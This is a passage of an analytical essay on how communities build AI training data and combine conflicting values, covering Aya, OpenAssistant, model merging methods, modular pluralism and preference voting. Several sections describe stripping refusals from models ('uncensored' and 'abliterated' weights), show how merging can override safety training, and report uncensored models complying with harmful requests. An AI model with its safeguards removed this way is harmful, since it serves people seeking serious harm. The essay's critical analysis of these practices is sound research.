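Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm, organised Aya to produce training data in languages that other projects had neglected. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered contributors in 119 countries. Over eight months they produced 204,114 pairs of requests and answers in 65 languages, with only about 2 per cent in English.

Aya's volunteer Language Ambassadors led the work in their own languages. The ambassador for Telugu, a language of southern India, told a newspaper that the group had included as many Sathakams, a traditional kind of poetry, as it could find. InstructLab had rejected poems, but Aya had people who had learned Sathakams at school. Contributors also disputed the coordinators' assumptions about what counted as a language or a dialect. This is good evidence for the view, since the volunteers influenced the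 project's rules as well as filling in its forms.

Aya's contributors checked one another's work by editing it. One person wrote a request and an answer, a second could rewrite either, and others gave the edited version a thumbs up or down. An original example earned two points, and rating and editing someone else's could earn three. Of the published pairs, 138,844 are originals and 65,270 are edited versions, including 43,641 edits of other Aya contributors' work.

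Singh and colleagues published every original in the languages they included, along with the edited version if at least five characters had changed. Publishing both is harmless when an editor has expanded a short answer. But if the doctor had advised a family to keep a diagnosis quiet, and the nurse had edited the answer to recommend telling the patient, the dataset would contain both, and a model trained on all of it would learn from both answers as if both were right.

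Halfway through, the organisers added the Aya Score to the leaderboard, showing the average rating others had given each contributor's examples. They also urged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Contributors then submitted more examples, and the answers became much longer. Across the project, editing made answers 25 per cent longer on average, and raters tended to approve of longer examples, though the correlation was weak (0.27). A shared score and a clear instruction can probably get thousands of strangers to change their answers in the same way, although other things may have changed at the same time. Length is easy to see and nobody has deep convictions about it, so this is only weak evidence that a score could get contributors to follow the same moral norms.

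### One speaker for a whole language

Aya drew on more countries than OpenAssistant, but some of its languages had very few contributors. The median was 15 per language. In 12 languages, the five most active people wrote everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi one person did all the writing and editing, which ruled out peer review. The Zulu data might well be more coherent than the English data, to which 130 people contributed, but its norms would be one person's. That would make it less legitimate even if it were more coherent, whereas the case for volunteers assumes that coherence and legitimacy go together.

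The totals were also uneven, with 14,597 examples in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish. About 68 per cent of registered users identified as male, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. The average contributor was active for five days. Some of the gaps were outside the project's control. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers started well but withdrew as civil war spread in Myanmar, and the Armenian ambassador left because of a conflict there.

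Singh and colleagues warn that the data for a language may reflect the priorities of a few people. French examples, for instance, might cover the food and songs of France in detail and leave out Québec, Togo and Senegal. A French speaker in Dakar would then use a model trained mostly on the customs of France, even though the project collected French separately to represent its speakers.

### What each project left to local judgement

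OpenAssistant used the same rules for every language. The assistant had to be polite and friendly, warn about risky subjects and present two sides of a contested question. The main exception was that the rules banned breaking the law of a volunteer's own country and defined hate speech as prejudice against legally protected groups, so what volunteers could write depended on where they lived. Insulting the king is a crime in Thailand, so a volunteer there could not write a scathing reply about the Thai monarchy that a volunteer in Germany could. OpenAssistant doesn't explain which rule the finished model should follow.

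Aya left much more to its contributors' judgment. Many languages require a speaker to choose between formal and familiar pronouns, and the choice can depend on age, status or profession. Singh and colleagues let contributors follow the norms of their own speech community, and asked those in doubt to imagine what voice they would expect from a language model. This seems right for manners, since no single rule would suit Japanese, Yoruba and French.

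They applied the same trust to offensive material. Aya's website had no label for toxic or harmful text, so contributors had to catch it while editing and rating. Nobody reported any in eight months, but this is not very reassuring because the website had no button for reporting it. Singh and colleagues thought the risk fairly low, though they could not guarantee that someone had checked every entry. They also observed that people differ about what is offensive, citing a request to define "woke". Cohere's researchers later studied the difference between local and global harms, but in the original dataset, whoever reviewed an entry decided whether it was offensive.

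Neither project tested whether its data, or a model trained on it, applied the same norm to the same case in different languages. OpenAssistant's rules made such consistency more likely. Aya's rules gave speakers more say over how a model should address them, but the resulting norms could vary with the few people who contributed.

### Donated chats and paid opinions

Later projects have changed what volunteers do. People who donate their chats to the ShareLM collection don't have to learn guidelines, and no second volunteer rates the answers they liked. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report more than 2.3 million conversations, but most came from existing datasets, and few people were using the browser extension as of 2024.

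*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a data collection that deals much more directly with values. The organisers asked 3,603 participants in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to talk to a model about something related to their values. The participants then judged the model's answers by their own opinions, whereas OpenAssistant had asked its raters to leave their personal beliefs aside. Disagreement was part of what Community Alignment's organisers wanted to record, but among OpenAssistant's raters it was a sign that somebody had misapplied a rule.

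The participants were paid workers rather than volunteers. A data-labelling company hired them at between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Paying people lets a project decide whom to recruit, so it doesn't have to depend on young men who follow machine learning on YouTube. But it also gives much of the power back to whoever funds the project and chooses the countries.

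## The view that contributors should train separately and merge

OpenAssistant needed servers, moderators and several pages of rules before thousands of strangers could write one dataset. On the third view, a community doesn't need most of this. Contributors who fine-tune the same base model separately don't have to agree on guidelines, wait for a reviewer or even know about each other, because somebody can merge their models later.

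Working separately also lets people use material they cannot publish. The hospice nurse's best examples might come from real conversations with patients' families. The nurse could not add these to a public dataset, but the hospice could train on them in-house and share only the weights. This is much more private than publishing the conversations, but not perfectly private, because a model can memorise and repeat passages of its training data.

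Merging might also solve the problem of forks that InstructLab's backers complained about. In *Git-Theta*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2023) counted more than 10,000 variants of BERT, an older language model, on Hugging Face and asked what would happen if people could combine the work behind them. If each contribution is a set of weights, a community might be able to add it, turn it down or take it out without retraining the model.

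### Adapters and task vectors

Most adapters use the method from *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which was designed to fine-tune models with fewer computing resources. A language model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA has the same shape as W. The adapted model uses W + BA. B starts at zero, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model.

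A single matrix in OpenAI's GPT-3 can have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, the contributor trains only 98,304 numbers for that matrix. By adapting some of GPT-3's matrices this way, Hu and colleagues cut the file they saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Anyone who has added BA to W can subtract it to get W back.

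*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to fine-tuning in general. It defined a task vector as the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights. For a matrix with a LoRA adapter, the task vector is BA. A developer can multiply a task vector by a number λ before adding it to the base model. A λ of 1 gives the fine-tuned model, a λ of 0.5 gives half of every change, and a negative λ pushes the model in the opposite direction.

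They used a negative λ to make a model less offensive. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments until 57 per cent of its output was toxic according to Detoxify, the program that OpenAssistant later used to check its moderation. They then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. This reduced the toxic share of its output from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, and it predicted Wikipedia text nearly as well as before. Fine-tuning on inoffensive comments reduced the toxic share only to 1.8 per cent.

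This gives the view some support, because it suggests that people can sometimes add or subtract a kind of behaviour as a block of weights. But toxicity is a crude trait that affects the wording of almost any answer. It is much less clear that there is a block of weights for being candid with dying patients unless they have asked not to know.

Ilharco and colleagues also added task vectors together. Models that combined two image classifiers kept 98.9 per cent of the separate models' accuracy on average, and the best combination of all eight kept 91.2 per cent. Most of the task vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, which probably helps explain why they interfered so little. The main exceptions were vectors for similar tasks, such as reading different kinds of digits. The nurse and the doctor trained on the same question, so they would probably change many of the same weights,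 and in opposite directions.

### Averaging, TIES and DARE

The simplest way to merge models is to average each weight across them, perhaps counting some models more than others. Song and Zheng give a formula that limits how much this can increase loss, which is a model's error on a set of examples. When two models are averaged, the merged model's loss can exceed the mean of their losses by at most L/8 times the squared distance between their weights, where L depends on how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance between the contributors' models reduces this maximum excess to a quarter.

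The formula uses one measure of error for both models, but the nurse and the doctor use different ones. Each has a set of examples on which the other's model does badly. The formula can limit the averaged model's error on either set, but it doesn't determine which advice a family should get.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, found two reasons why averaging loses information. Fine-tuning makes many small changes that hardly matter, and averaging one model's important change with another's unimportant one shrinks it. Two models may also change the same weight in opposite directions, so that the changes cancel out. Their method, TIES, deals with both problems in three steps:

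1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest changes, usually the top 20 per cent, and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes from all the models. If the total is positive, the weight will go up, and if it is negative, the weight will go down.
3. Average only the changes that go in the chosen direction, ignoring zeros and discarding the changes that go the other way. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the base model.

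TIES usually did better than averaging but did not match ordinary training. On a set of language tasks, T5-large models scored 59.6 when merged by averaging and, after some tuning, 76.9 when merged with TIES. A single model trained on data from all the tasks scored 88.1. Contributors who keep their data to themselves may therefore have to accept a noticeably worse model.

DARE ("drop and rescale") prepares task vectors for merging. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each change to zero with probability p and divided the surviving changes by 1 − p. If p is 0.9, a change of 0.8 becomes 8 one time in ten and zero otherwise, so its average is still 0.8. Across billions of weights, the random errors this introduces largely cancel. Models kept nearly all their ability after losing 90 per cent of their fine-tuning changes, and sometimes after losing 99 per cent.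 The method stopped working when further pre-training had made the changes much larger.

After DARE with p at 0.9, two contributors' changes both survive at only about 1 per cent of the weights, so they rarely overlap. But DARE doesn't change the expected value of their sum, so it doesn't resolve the conflict when the nurse's and the doctor's training change a weight in opposite directions.

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a single formula that covers many merging methods. The developer multiplies each contributor's changes by a mask of ones and zeros, which determines which changes are kept, and by a weight for that contributor, which determines how much they count. The developer then adds the results to the base model.

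### A worked example

Suppose a model has only three weights. Its developers have trained it to handle dangerous requests safely, which changed the weights by 0.8, 0.2 and 0. A contributor has separately trained the same base model to write better fiction, which changed them by −0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. These changes are much larger than real ones. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually changes a weight by less than 0.002.

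| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Contributor's training | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TIES without trimming | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Averaging nearly erases the safety training's largest change, while TIES keeps it. The two changes to the first weight have a positive sum, 0.2, so TIES discards the contributor's −0.6 and uses the safety training's 0.8. Both changes to the second weight are positive, so TIES averages them. For the third weight, it ignores the zero and uses 0.5.

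Suppose a second contributor also changes the first weight by −0.6. The total is now −0.4, so TIES discards the safety training's 0.8 and sets the change to −0.6. This can happen even if neither contributor had any view about safety and both just wanted livelier villains.

TIES thus settles each conflict by the total size of the changes, without taking into account how a weight affects the model's conduct. A contributor can win a conflict alone by making a larger change, which longer training will often produce. Someone who uploads the same model twice under different names could also count twice if the person merging doesn't notice. Trimming can make the outcome more one-sided. If each vector in the table keeps only its largest change, the merged model gets 0.8 on the first weight and nothing else, so the contributor's work disappears.

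A flipped weight does not prove that the model has become unsafe, because many weights together produce each answer and others may compensate. A community also cannot use such conflicts to find people who disagree. Yadav and colleagues found opposite signs even among models trained for the same task, and found more of them as they merged more models. The nurse and the doctor really disagree, but in any single weight their disagreement would look much like the ordinary differences between two training runs.

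### Merging on a laptop

The best-known tool for merging is MergeKit, which Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) describe in *Arcee's MergeKit*. The user writes a short recipe that names the models, the method and settings such as how much each model counts. MergeKit loads only the weights it needs for each operation, so it can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. In the web version, the user uploads a recipe and enters a Hugging Face access token, and the program publishes the merged model on Hugging Face. By 2024 people had used MergeKit to make thousands of models. For some of these, they stacked layers from several models into a larger one instead of combining weights, a practice they called "FrankenMerging".

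Merging became popular partly because it produced high scores. Song and Zheng report that merged models reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models by their scores on standard tests. Yu and colleagues used DARE to make one that ranked first among models with seven billion weights, and they did the merging on ordinary processors. A hobbyist could try many combinations and keep whichever scored best. In that case the makers of the tests would have more influence over the merged model than the people who trained the original models, and a change in its manners or moral advice would go unnoticed unless it affected the score.

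Goddard and colleagues used several methods to merge Meditron-7B, a model trained on medical text, with the chat version of Llama 2. The best merges beat both original models on a medical licensing exam and on MMLU. (Goddard and colleagues write that all the merges beat Meditron on the medical tests, but one scored 36.4 on the licensing exam, below Meditron's 38.4.) All six tests measured knowledge or reasoning, so a hospice considering the model would learn from them that it knew more medicine, but not whether it still talked to patients the way Llama 2 did.

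MergeKit's output is an ordinary model, so other people can use it in further merges. Suppose one person averages the nurse's model with the doctor's, and another person likes the result and averages it with the nurse's original. The final model is three-quarters nurse and one-quarter doctor, although nobody chose that ratio. With TIES, a contributor whose work is included through two different merges can outvote someone whose work is included through one, like the second contributor in the worked example. To notice this, the person merging would have to trace the origins of every model they use.

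### Who checks a merge

In the MergeKit procedure, only the person who makes a merge has to check it. Goddard and colleagues commit to finding and reducing biases in merged models, but the web version publishes merges without a test or a second reviewer. Unlike at InstructLab, a person who publishes a merge on Hugging Face is its contributor, reviewer and maintainer, and others can examine the model only after it is public.

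They would start with its model card, the description published with it. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models on Hugging Face, checked whether each model's metadata named a training dataset available on the site and whether it included any test results. Uploaders can leave out both. The cards and metadata didn't contain enough information for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from the site, so researchers recruited four annotators, who searched papers and code repositories when necessary to find out, for example, whether a model derived from another and whether its training data was fully documented.

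A published recipe improves on this because it lists the merged models and their proportions, so anyone with the same models can repeat the merge. But it doesn't describe the norms that the models' makers had in mind. To learn that the nurse's model favours telling patients the truth, a user would have to ask the model or find the nurse's own model card, which might not mention it.

It is hard to say how common merging was in 2026. Song and Zheng call it a mainstream part of language-model development, and reuse in general is common. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face, with about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million recorded links from parent models to their descendants. The links cover merges, adapters, ordinary fine-tuning and quantization (storing weights less precisely to save memory).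 *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 7 per cent of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from an original, but these rounds need not have been merges. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among two million models, in which only merges have more than one parent.

### Systems for one shared model

Most community merges add another model to the site, so the community does not end up with a single model to maintain together. Researchers have built several systems that could provide one.

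Kandpal, Raffel and colleagues made Git-Theta as an extension of Git, the program that most software developers use to record and combine changes to code. Git-Theta divides a model into groups of weights and stores only the groups that have changed. If two contributors have changed the same group, Git-Theta lets the person merging keep either contributor's version, go back to the version before both changes, or average the two. In a trial with a version of T0, they trained two branches on different tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Averaging the branches raised the score on one of the tests.

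Git-Theta's stored history would help a community keep a model's values consistent. If a model started giving families different advice, maintainers could look for the version in which the advice changed and restore the one before it. But Git-Theta can show them only which weights changed, so they would have to question both versions to choose sensibly between them.

In *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, Raffel suggested another way to avoid conflicts, by building models from separate parts and letting contributors update different ones. The nurse's and doctor's weights would then never cancel each other out, but the model would still need a way to select which part answers a family's question.

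*ColD Fusion* (Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues, 2022) proposed merging in rounds. Contributors download the current model, fine-tune it on their own data and upload the result. A central repository averages the uploads, and the average becomes the starting point for the next round. The researchers tested this over 30 rounds with eight simulated contributors in each, using the small language model RoBERTa and 35 datasets. When they fine-tuned the final model on each dataset, it scored up to 2.33 points higher on average than the original RoBERTa did. A model first trained on all the data together gained 1.62 points.

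This is good evidence that people can improve a model together without sharing data, but weak evidence about values. The datasets covered tasks such as recognising the topic or sentiment of a text, and no simulated contributor tried to teach the opposite of what another taught. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that a real platform would need a way to detect malicious or faulty models sent by contributors. They suggest evaluating the shared model regularly and looking for unusually large updates.

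Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LoraHub*, imagined a marketplace where people share or sell adapters. A user with a new task supplies a few examples, and a program searches for the combination of adapters that does best on them. In their experiments, they gave the program 20 adapters, chosen at random from a larger collection, and five examples of each task. On 27 difficult tasks, the combined adapters scored 34.7 on average. The base model scored 27.0 alone and 37.3 with the five examples included in each question, which made the questions about five times as long.

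A community could use the same procedure for values by writing five good answers about terminal diagnoses and letting the program find the adapters that fit them. Whoever wrote the answers would then have great influence over the model, and five answers on one subject would be little evidence of what the chosen adapters do on others.

LoraHub's way of combining adapters also makes each contributor's share harder to separate. It takes weighted sums of the B matrices and of the A matrices, then multiplies the two sums. With two adapters and weights w₁ and w₂, the result is (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂)(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂). This contains each contributor's own product, but also the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which neither contributor trained.

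### Taking a contribution out again

How easily a community can remove a contributor's work depends on how it merged the models. If the merged model is the base model plus a weighted sum of task vectors, a maintainer who has kept the contributor's file can subtract their share exactly. With LoraHub, the maintainer sets the contributor's weight to zero, which also removes the products of their matrices with other contributors' matrices. The maintainer may then need to search for new weights for the remaining adapters.

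To remove a contributor from a TIES merge, the maintainer has to rerun the merge without them, which can change how the model reflects everyone else's work. In the worked example, removing the second contributor changes the first weight from −0.6 back to 0.8, so the first contributor is overruled on a weight where the two of them had prevailed together.

ColD Fusion makes removal hardest because everyone in later rounds trains on top of the earlier contributions. If the doctor objects in round 20 to something the nurse contributed in round 3, the maintainers can return to the model from round 2, but they lose everyone's work since then. They could ask those contributors to train again, if they can still find them and the contributors still have their data.

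## The view that one model need not hold one set of values

However contributors merge their work, they end up with one model that still has to advise the family about the diagnosis. On the fourth view, the nurse and the doctor don't have to agree on what it should say, because each community can keep its own version of the model, or its own module attached to a shared one, and users can choose between them. InstructLab's backers treated forks as a problem to solve, but on this view they are a reasonable way to end an argument.

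### Hartford's argument

In May 2023, the developer Eric Hartford argued in *Uncensored Models* that no single alignment is right for everyone. Developers had trained many open chat models on ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals, so the models learned to refuse similar things. Hartford thought the models' norms broadly matched American popular culture, American law and liberal politics. Users in other countries, and many Americans, had no say in those norms. Hartford removed the refusals and the answers that looked biased from an existing dataset and trained new models on the rest.

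Hartford's main reason in the essay is that people belong to different cultures and factions: "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model." The examples include Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims. Hartford also argues that alignment gets in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it, and that a model on someone's own computer should do what its owner wants, as a toaster does. Hartford wanted "composable alignment", in which people add the values they prefer to an unaligned model that follows instructions.

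The points about novels and toasters would hold even if everybody shared the same values. The other two amount to a plan for a divided community to remove the inherited norms first and then let each group add its own. Hartford conceded that OpenAI's alignment was pretty good for general purposes, and that popular public chatbots should resist answering dangerous questions. The dispute is therefore about whether every model, including those people run at home, has to refuse such questions.

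The plan's starting point is less neutral than it sounds. One reader asked in the comments how Hartford could tell which answers were biased, and whether removing them would just push the model in another direction. The remaining answers also came from ChatGPT, so a group that built on one of these models would start with many of OpenAI's assumptions about tone, family and good advice, even though the model no longer refused requests.

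### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that preference training fits a model to an average person and treats disagreement as noise. They also argue that accepting competing values is itself a value in many societies. They define three ways a model can be pluralistic.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. Developers may exclude some answers for safety. Such a model would respond to a question about the terminal diagnosis by explaining both the nurse's approach and the doctor's, much as OpenAssistant's rules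 required for questions of opinion. The danger is false balance, in which a weak position gets as much space as a strong one.

A steerable model takes a question and a perspective, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a single value, and answers from that perspective. A family could ask for advice that puts the patient's right to know first, or advice that respects the family's role. Somebody has to decide which perspectives to allow, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to rule out hate speech. They also warn that broad categories can reduce people to stereotypes.

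A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60 per cent of them would tell the patient, the model recommends it 60 per cent of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey, but a family asking for advice would get an answer that depends on chance. Sorensen and colleagues agree that such randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control.

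Distributional pluralism conflicts directly with value coherence, because the model treats the same case differently on different occasions. The other two kinds can be compatible with coherence, since an Overton-pluralistic model can follow the same norm everywhere by setting out the reasonable options, and a steerable model can be consistent within each perspective.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether ordinary alignment makes models less varied. They compared models' answers with people's answers to international surveys, using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two groups choose each answer at the same rate as each other. With alignment, the distance between Google's Gemma 7B and Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and its distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The Japanese and American respondents were only 0.26 apart. Distances also rose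 for most of the other models they tested.

This is good evidence that alignment narrows a model's answers, partly because the aligned models put more of their probability on a few options. It is weaker evidence that the answers got worse, because a model that always gave the same thoughtful advice about a diagnosis would also differ greatly in its answers from a population that disagreed about it.

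### A main model that consults community models

Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, built a system in which each community has a model of its own. They made six community models by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct with LoRA on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. When a user asks a question, every community model writes a comment. A main model, such as ChatGPT, then uses the comments in a way that depends on the kind of pluralism wanted:

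- For an Overton answer, the main model summarises all the comments in one response.
- For a steered answer, it selects the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its response on that.
- For a distributional answer, it calculates the probability of each possible answer separately with each comment in view. The system then averages these probabilities, giving each community a weight, such as its share of the population.

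Suppose there are only two communities, and the main model recommends telling the patient with probability 0.9 after reading the nurse's comment and 0.2 after reading the doctor's. With a weight of 0.6 for the nurse's community and 0.4 for the doctor's, the combined probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. Whoever sets the weights therefore has much the same power as someone who designs a voting system.

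The community models helped in all three modes. In one steering test, the main model had to judge whether a given value supported an action, opposed it or could go either way. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 60 to 73 per cent. When asked to answer American surveys as a member of a particular group, it matched the group's most common answer 56.4 per cent of the time, compared with 53.1 per cent without help. Feng and colleagues report that Overton answers covered 68.5 per cent more of the relevant values on average. But coverage started low, and with ChatGPT as the main model and the original six communities, the answers still reflected only about 29 per cent of the values listed for each situation.

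The most useful result for a community project is that a new group can join without anyone retraining the existing models. The original six models drew on Western news outlets and Reddit, and they improved the match with survey answers far more for the United States than for Nigeria. Adding a model trained on African cultural norms brought answers for Nigeria and Kenya 6.7 per cent closer to those countries' surveys, while answers for unrelated countries stayed about as close as before. Adding an Asian model brought answers for Japan and India 5.2 per cent closer. But Feng and colleagues trained only one such model per continent, so the Japanese doctor would have to share a model with the rest of Asia, where most of the world's population lives.

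The final answer also depends heavily on the main model. Feng and colleagues checked its answers with a program that tests whether one text implies another. Only 51.2 per cent of the community models' comments appeared in the final answer, and 33.8 per cent of the answer's sentences contained material that no community model had supplied. The doctor's community could train its module carefully and still find its advice missing about half the time. The developer of the main model would therefore have more influence over the result than readers might expect in a modular system.

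*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method that trains a single small model to give several perspectives without the modules. This makes the system simpler but leaves a community with no separate part to correct or withdraw.

### Consistent versions in an inconsistent family

If the hospice and the doctor's hospital each publish a version of the model, each version can apply its publisher's norm to every case, however the user words the question. Testers can check whether it does, because each version has a definite standard to meet. On this view, each version should be consistent with itself, but it is acceptable that the versions give contradictory advice.

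This is better for the two siblings who disagree about telling their parent, because separate versions let them see that they are choosing between norms. But each sibling can still choose the version that matches their own view, so the family may be no closer to a decision.

Model families can be much more consistent when one developer controls them. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), found that the tendency to refuse or comply was stable within a family across generations and sizes. Independent modifications can break that pattern. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0 per cent of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. A modified model's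 base model is therefore a poor guide to what it will refuse.

Dividing a community also leaves some disagreements inside each part. Christians disagree about divorce, and nurses at the same hospice may disagree about when to be blunt. A group small enough to agree on everything might have too few people to write the examples and test the model, as with Aya's Zulu data, which all came from a single contributor.

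Users also probably do not choose versions for their values. Models made by supervised fine-tuning of another model account for 21 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, but people may download them because they are good at coding or Portuguese. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that use models with weakened safeguards. Hartford's own family of models, Dolphin, powered 30 per cent of them, mainly because Ollama, a popular tool for running models at home, offers it by default and lets developers add it with one command. Developers seem to have chosen Dolphin more for convenience than for its values.

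### Versions with the safeguards removed

The main objection to separate versions is that some of them will help people do serious harm. Thousands of models that might do so already exist. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, whose makers had edited the weights to suppress refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. Using a slightly wider set of labels, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, put the number at over 6,500 in July.

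Many of these are copies. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed versions that other people had made to run on ordinary computers. Production of originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a tool that automated the work was released in late 2025. These figures are approximate because 10a Labs used a language model to sort the entries and nobody checked its accuracy.

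Downloads are harder to interpret. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million across 8,608 repositories up to September 2025. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. One person can download a model many times. The count also probably includes some models that had lost no safeguards, because Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", and it leaves out 837 repositories with no available figures.

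Defenders reply that publishing the weights already permits all this. Anyone can retrain an open model, and a community that refuses to host an uncensored version cannot stop others from hosting it. Removal after publication does little, because copies survive on other accounts and sites. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated tool, told NPR that models are tools, and objected that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* partly supports the defenders, arguing that preference training works best at protecting everyday users from accidents and that adversaries can get around it.

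Refusals won't stop a determined expert, as the reply says, but most people are not determined experts. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher, told Stokel-Walker that criminals removing safeguards for themselves is different from a website distributing models without safeguards to everyone. The potential harm has also grown since Hartford wrote about curiosity and novels. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in September 2026. The model produced working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts. In a separate test, with its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request.

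The point about accidents also counts against uncensored versions for general use. Someone may choose one because it is frank about sex or politics, and lose protection they would have wanted in a crisis. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism prevention, told NPR that some of these models cheerfully encourage users who propose violence, which could be dangerous for a lonely person.

Sorensen and colleagues want customisation within limits, which is easier to defend than Hartford's position. A project that runs the model on its own servers can offer the nurse's module and the doctor's, and refuse one from a violent group. A project that releases its weights can set the same limits for its official versions but cannot enforce them on versions other people make.

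### Knowing whose norms a version follows

Separate versions can be more transparent about their values than a general-purpose model. Users of InstructLab's main model, for example, could not know whose ethical guidelines it was meant to follow. If a hospice publishes a version under its own name and attaches its standard for difficult conversations, users know whose standard the model is meant to follow and can read it. Even from the word "uncensored", users can tell that a model will probably not refuse.

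Many labels fall well short of this. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues identified 11,598 models without proper safeguards, some of which had never had any. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5 per cent of them as not suitable for all audiences. The models' descriptions were often incomplete. In one case, the researchers had to infer that a model lacked safeguards from the name of a toxic dataset in its training record. The developer of the original model may know no more than the users do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a safety evaluation covers only the model tested, and that nothing ensures that anyone evaluates models derived from it before people use them.

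Users cannot reliably learn which values a version has by asking it a few questions. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well models followed the decision-making policies of different organisations. In one field, models made similarly accurate decisions even though some followed the policy much more closely than others in their reasoning. Two versions could likewise agree on the easy cases a family thinks to try, but disagree when the patient has asked a question that nobody wants to answer.

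## Whose norms prevail when contributors disagree

Unless a community splits its model into separate versions, contributors who disagree all shape one set of weights. Training depends on judgments about which answer to a request is better, so the project must combine conflicting opinions into a single signal. The method it chooses can affect the result as much as the opinions do.

### Nine raters and three replies

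Kilcher and colleagues merged the volunteers' rankings of replies using a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. The method compares replies two at a time and counts how many people prefer each. It then accepts these results one by one, starting with the largest majority, and skips any that contradict those already accepted.

Suppose a woman caring for her dying father at home asks whether she can give him his next dose of morphine early. Reply A refuses to discuss it. Reply B warns her of the danger and then helps. Reply C helps without a warning. Nine people rank the replies:

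- Four choose A, B, C. They don't want a model to advise on morphine, but if it does, they want a warning.
- Three choose B, C, A. They want the model to help, preferably with a warning.
- Two choose C, A, B. They dislike lectures and would prefer even a refusal to one.

The warning beats plain help by 7 to 2, the refusal beats the warning by 6 to 3, and plain help beats the refusal by 5 to 4. Each reply loses to one of the others. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it can occur even when each person's ranking is consistent.

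Ranked pairs accepts the 7–2 result and then the 6–3 result, which together put the refusal first, the warning second and plain help last. It skips the 5–4 result because that contradicts this order, so the refusal wins even though five of the nine people prefer plain help to it. This is defensible, because any order must overrule some majority and this one overrules the smallest. But OpenAssistant instructed volunteers in its guidelines to warn about risky subjects and not to dodge questions, which favours the warning. A vote can therefore produce a norm that differs from the written rules the voters were supposed to apply.

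OpenAssistant's developers split each merged ranking into pairs to train a reward model, which scores replies. These pairs do not show how large the majorities were. Training would treat the preference for the refusal over plain help, which five people opposed, the same as the preference for the warning over plain help, which seven supported. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes this as a general problem with merged labels and recommends publishing each rater's preferences, much as courts record dissenting opinions alongside a binding judgment.

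In the settings that Kilcher and colleagues published, the website collected at most two replies to a message and required three rankings. Two replies cannot form a cycle, so ranked pairs becomes a majority vote among three people. If three of the nine raters, chosen at random, compare only the refusal and plain help, the refusal wins in 34 of the 84 possible groups, or about 40 per cent. Over many similar requests, the dataset would favour refusing in some cases and helping in others only because different raters were online.

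### How preference training counts votes

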